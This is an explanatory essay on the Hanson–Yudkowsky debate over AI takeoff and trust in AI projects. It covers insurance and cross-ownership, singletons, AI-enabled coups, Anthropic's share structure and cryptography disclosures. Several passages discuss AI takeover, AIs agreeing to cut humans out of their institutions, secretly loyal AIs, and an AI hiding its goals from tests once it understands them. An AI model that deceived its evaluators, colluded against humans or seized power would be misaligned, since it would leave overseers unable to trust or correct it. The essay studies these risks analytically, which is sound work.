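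He added that the chatbots of 2023 were especially unlike the broadly capable, self-improving agents that people feared. That point is weaker now that models work as agents and help to build their successors. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to his forecast, also objects that economic growth models aren't meant to predict one-off catastrophes, such as the effects of a 100-megaton bomb. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that AI is more like a bomb than like farming or industry. A stronger objection to his forecast is that there are few past transitions to generalise from, which Hanson has acknowledged.

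Yudkowsky has changed his account of how the rise might begin. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he still treated the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. That is close to his earlier question about k. But in an online discussion in September 2021, he said that during the 2010s deep learning had grown more capable and more general "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended when arguing with Hanson.

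He now allowed that an AI might become much more powerful before it could do much to improve itself, simply because its developers used more computing power and trained it for longer. He called this a "slide" and said he couldn't predict its speed. He remained confident that a slide would eventually reach an edge, beyond which the AI would improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He thought the edge was not very far above human ability, and possibly below it.

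## Is trusting an AI project like trusting any powerful team?

Yudkowsky objected to the word "unfriendly" in "Friendliness Factors" because Hanson was writing about one competitor's dominance, while Yudkowsky's own concern was an AI's values. He thought "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a clearer title. He also asked whether Hanson was assuming that any mind in a superior position would behave like a bully. Yudkowsky thought many possible minds would, but not one whose goals weighed heavily against making people unhappy.

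In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", published on 5 December 2008, Hanson distinguished *project friendliness*, which is how the winners of a technological race treat the losers, from *product friendliness*, which is whether the created minds cooperate with their creators or rebel. A laboratory could fail only at project friendliness by building a perfectly obedient AI and using it to ruin everyone else, or only at product friendliness by losing control of its AI despite meaning to share everything.

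Hanson thought projects would fail mainly because of the distrust that hampers all human cooperation, while products would fail mainly because their makers judged badly and overestimated their control. He said he wasn't sure which problem people meant by "friendly AI". Yudkowsky replied in a comment that, "without the tiniest trace of hesitation", it was the problem with products.

The remark in "Friendly Teams" about "the usual human ways" of judging a team therefore concerns the problem that worried Yudkowsky less.

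### How rivals could share the winnings

Hanson began his post with Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend money to the great powers before the First World War. A player whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought competing AI projects could similarly reduce conflict by buying shares in each other.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two equally matched projects compete for a prize of 100. If each owns 40 percent of the other, the winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40. Each project still expects 50 on average, but winning is now worth only 20 more than losing, so each has much less reason to sabotage its rival or skip safety tests. Projects could also merge or share information.

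In "Wrapping Up", Hanson proposed making AI developers liable for harm to outsiders. He wrote that people should be allowed to raise pit bulls only if they can pay for the damage the dogs might do, and that AI developers should likewise show they can pay for damage, perhaps through insurance. He had already noted that developers might otherwise take too much risk, because they could collect most of the gains from an AI that cooperates while bearing only part of the losses from one that rebels.

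For example, suppose success would earn a developer $10 billion, a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. A developer with $5 billion to lose will go ahead, because it would gain almost $10 billion on average. Everyone else would lose about $100 billion on average. If the developer had to buy full insurance, it would cost at least that much, so the developer would have to give up or make the AI safer. If it could cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, the insurance might cost about $1 billion and the project would be worth doing.

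Insurance works here only if the insurer can estimate the risk, has $10 trillion and survives the disaster. Hanson recognised the problem of estimating the risk. He read Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate how dangerous a new AI was, which would make the premium far too low.

Shares and insurance contracts also need someone to enforce them. They can restrain a winner that still depends on courts and customers, but a winner strong enough to ignore the courts could ignore its shareholders too. In a comment under "Wrapping Up", reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky argued that trade between people relies on an evolved sense of honour as well as enforcement, and that an economy without it would have to spend vastly more on policing. He thought AIs might lack this sense and could easily agree to cut slow, defenceless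 humans out of the system.

Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. Selfish people would find it harder to cooperate in small groups, but large-scale cooperation depends on institutions, and AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves. An attack on humans would endanger those institutions. This is a good reason for AIs to keep *some* system of property rights. But they might be able to keep one that excluded humans, as human societies with well-developed property law have often excluded other humans.

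### Could talk of a takeover start a war?

In "Total Tech Wars" (29 November), Hanson warned that people could bring about a ruinous conflict over AI by expecting one. Any new technology helps some people more than others, so people can describe it as a contest, and any contest as a total war, in which each side refuses to cooperate and puts everything into winning. If a substantial group believes such a war is under way, its rivals may have to fight too. Hanson added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technology races they thought their country had to win, and had usually overestimated the advantage of being first.

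Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war", which he thought might provoke violence, and preferred "winner-take-all". The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", he defined a *winner-take-all technology* as one that tends to leave one party with the option of ruling all the others. Using that option would create a *singleton*, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. The party might decline the option, or it might rule well. A democratic world government with its own army would also be a singleton.

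Yudkowsky thought that whether a technology is winner-take-all depends on how hard the next advance is to reach and to share, and only sometimes on what people expect. He described three possibilities in the comments on Hanson's post:

| Path of progress | If projects share advances | If projects keep advances secret |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steep | Nobody dominates | One project pulls ahead and dominates |
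| Containing cliffs | One further discovery can still let a project take over | One project can take over |

Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which fear makes projects secretive and secrecy produces a winner, is possible only on the somewhat steep path. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably on this path, but that AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that he was still waiting for the argument that AI was so different from every earlier technology. The close race among today's laboratories suggests that none has yet gone over a cliff, but it doesn't rule out one ahead.

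Yudkowsky also asked what Hanson would do if he came to believe in sudden, local jumps in power. Hanson said that in a total war he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor answer because someone who expected such a jump should first look for ways to avoid the war.

In his reply, Hanson warned that someone who tells the world they are building an AI that will take it over sounds like they are declaring total war. He compared this to a person stepping on an ant. The person may not be trying very hard, but the ant would see things differently, and a person who badly underestimated the ant could get hurt. If AIs can't easily take over the world, a project that announces such a plan may cause a serious conflict and gain nothing.

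### A goal that rivals could accept

Yudkowsky thought he had tried hard to avoid that conflict. He didn't want programmers to give an AI their own politics, such as libertarianism or social democracy. Under his proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they had thought things through, and act where those wishes agreed. He argued that if every competent and well-meaning project adopted a goal like this, they would have little to fight about and could cooperate.

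Yudkowsky restated the idea later in December in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he objected to Hanson's description of it as total war on the rest of humanity. Hanson answered in the comments that even a goal built from everyone's wishes was still Yudkowsky's choice of goal. He said many people would not be grateful to live under it and would see the attempt as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares. He argued that this person acts on a personal preference for fairness, but isn't doing the same thing as someone who takes the whole pie.

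The comparison to cutting a pie is a good defence of the goal, but it doesn't help much with trust. Everyone can see how a pie has been cut, while outsiders can't see what goal a project has put into its AI. They have to believe that the project described the goal accurately and succeeded in building what it described. When Hanson suggested that a two-year foom might give the world time to notice the AI and destroy it, Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A secret project would avoid provoking anyone, but outsiders couldn't check its goal.

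Hanson accepted that Yudkowsky's conclusion followed from its premises. In "Stuck In Throat" (30 November), he summarised the premises as saying that an AI could go from much stupider to much smarter than people in under a week, that nobody could contain it afterwards, and that people could learn little about its goals from its earlier behaviour. If nobody could stop other projects from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals its makers had chosen carefully and really knew. Hanson wrote that he didn't disagree with this last step. In the comments on "Singletons Rule OK", he said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

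Hanson thought that seeking a decisive lead could be justified, but that the premises needed to justify it were improbable and acting on them by mistake would be dangerous. Every project that considers itself the most responsible one can use the same reasoning to justify seeking a lead, including projects that are wrong about themselves.

### Trust in today's AI companies

People judging whether to trust a general or a politician rely partly on the others whose help that person needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If machines replaced all but ten of the plotters, that chance would rise to about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether AI can do the work of soldiers and officials.

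*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, names leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. It treats established democracies as vulnerable too. Some of its proposed safeguards resemble Hanson's, such as giving several parties access to the most advanced systems and having governments buy from several independent suppliers. It also recommends auditing AI systems for *secret loyalties* (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group), a check that vouching for the head of a company could not replace.

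A secretly loyal AI would pass Hanson's test of product friendliness, since it cooperates with whoever made it loyal. Carl Shulman made a similar point in 2008 about emulated workers. He argued that if owners could control these workers well enough to keep their own wealth safe, they could also use the workers to take over the world. Better control of AI therefore makes it more important to be able to trust the people in charge.

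Anthropic is a test case for whether outsiders can gain influence by buying shares. The company's filing to go public created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a company that owns a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). This control has little to do with how much of Anthropic they own. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2 percent, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026).

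The founders' control is limited. A separate trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The founders also lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but that it also leaves a small group to decide questions of safety and access.

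A rival or a worried citizen can therefore buy a share of Anthropic's profits but can't buy control, as a player can in Imperial. That keeps half of Hanson's remedy, since outsiders who share the profits have less reason to fear losing the race. They must rely on the founders, the trustees and the law to govern the company's conduct. Those are fairly ordinary grounds for trusting a powerful team, and the founders' control also prevents a less careful buyer from taking over.

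A more direct test came in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. For a time, the companies knew something that could have given them an advantage over almost everyone who relied on the affected systems. They told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and began moving their own systems to safer standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

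The companies' behaviour is a reason to trust them. They reported the weaknesses, urged everyone to switch, and said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public. Separate discoveries also fit Hanson's expectation that one team rarely keeps a lead. But the public had no say in who heard first. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their statements.

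Earlier in the year, Anthropic had been more open about an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. It told HAWK's inventors in June, shared advance copies with government and industry, and then published the full details. The difference is easy to defend, because publishing an attack on cryptography that people already use could help criminals. But it means Hanson's advice to share information is hardest to follow when the information is most powerful.

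Rivals have occasionally shared less dangerous information. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models to find problems their own tests might have missed. But they tested publicly available models, and a company that wanted a secret advantage would keep it in an unreleased model.

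### Can tests show what a stronger AI will want?

After Yudkowsky said product friendliness was his main concern, Hanson added a proposal to his post. He wrote that if every project agreed the problem was very serious, they would isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values, and slow development enough to follow what was happening. He saw the danger as coming from the few most overconfident project leaders. Designing and advertising a solution might change their minds, but Hanson thought prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might do more to create a believable consensus.

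Yudkowsky agreed that overconfident leaders were a problem, but thought that careful ones would fail too. An AI might rewrite itself a billion times, and its final goals would have to survive every change. If each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of permanently spoiling the goals, they would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving all billion changes. Raising that to 99 percent would require cutting the risk per change to about 1 in 100 billion. Nobody could establish a rate that low by trial and error, so Yudkowsky wanted mathematics that could guarantee it, which he admitted he didn't have.

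He also thought testing would fail for a statistical reason. If an AI behaves well in 1,000 randomly chosen tests, one can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 cases in 1,000, provided that later cases come from the same pool. But an AI that has become far more powerful than its makers is in a situation that no test of its weaker version included. Similarly, an employee who never steals while the manager is watching might still steal when the manager is away.

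Good intentions wouldn't help with this. Yudkowsky called them common and easy to have, and thought good researchers stood out by knowing how easily a single mistake could be fatal. On this view, someone could judge a team's character perfectly and still not know whether its AI was safe.

Hanson asked why testing an AI as it passed through near-human levels would reveal *nothing* useful about its later values. This is a fair question, and Yudkowsky himself sometimes made a weaker claim. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says only that testing is not enough to guarantee that an AI has the right values, which leaves open that tests could provide useful evidence. If developers test an AI after each small increase in ability, they never have to predict very far ahead, and they may see its goals begin to change. They would lose this advantage if a foom took only a few weeks, or if the AI understood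 the tests well enough to hide its goals.

Hanson also asked why it wouldn't be enough to convince others that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky said, since they would then help solve it and hold back until someone had. Yudkowsky had already said, in the comment Hanson was answering, that publicising the dangers would help up to a point but that the missing mathematics was the hardest part. The two positions are more compatible than either man suggested, because a pause doesn't produce a solution by itself but does give more people more time to look for one.

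### How far trained values carry over

Developers now train values into AI models by example and feedback, and can measure whether those values appear in new situations. If a model trained on a set of ethical dilemmas then scores better on others of the same kind, it may have acquired a value it will act on elsewhere, or it may only have learned to handle such dilemmas.

A separate audit, with tasks that look nothing like the training cases, would help show whether the model's values had improved in general. If the model did no better on the audit, a developer who looked only at the test score would wrongly think they had. That is similar, on a small scale, to the mistake Yudkowsky warned about.

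A good audit result would be more encouraging for Hanson's approach, since training in one setting would have improved behaviour in another. It still wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's main worry, because a model that needs its makers' approval has a reason to behave well that a much more powerful one might lack. Developers can narrow the gap between the models they have audited and more powerful ones by repeating separate audits on each stronger model, as Hanson proposed, but only if they wait for the results before building the next one.
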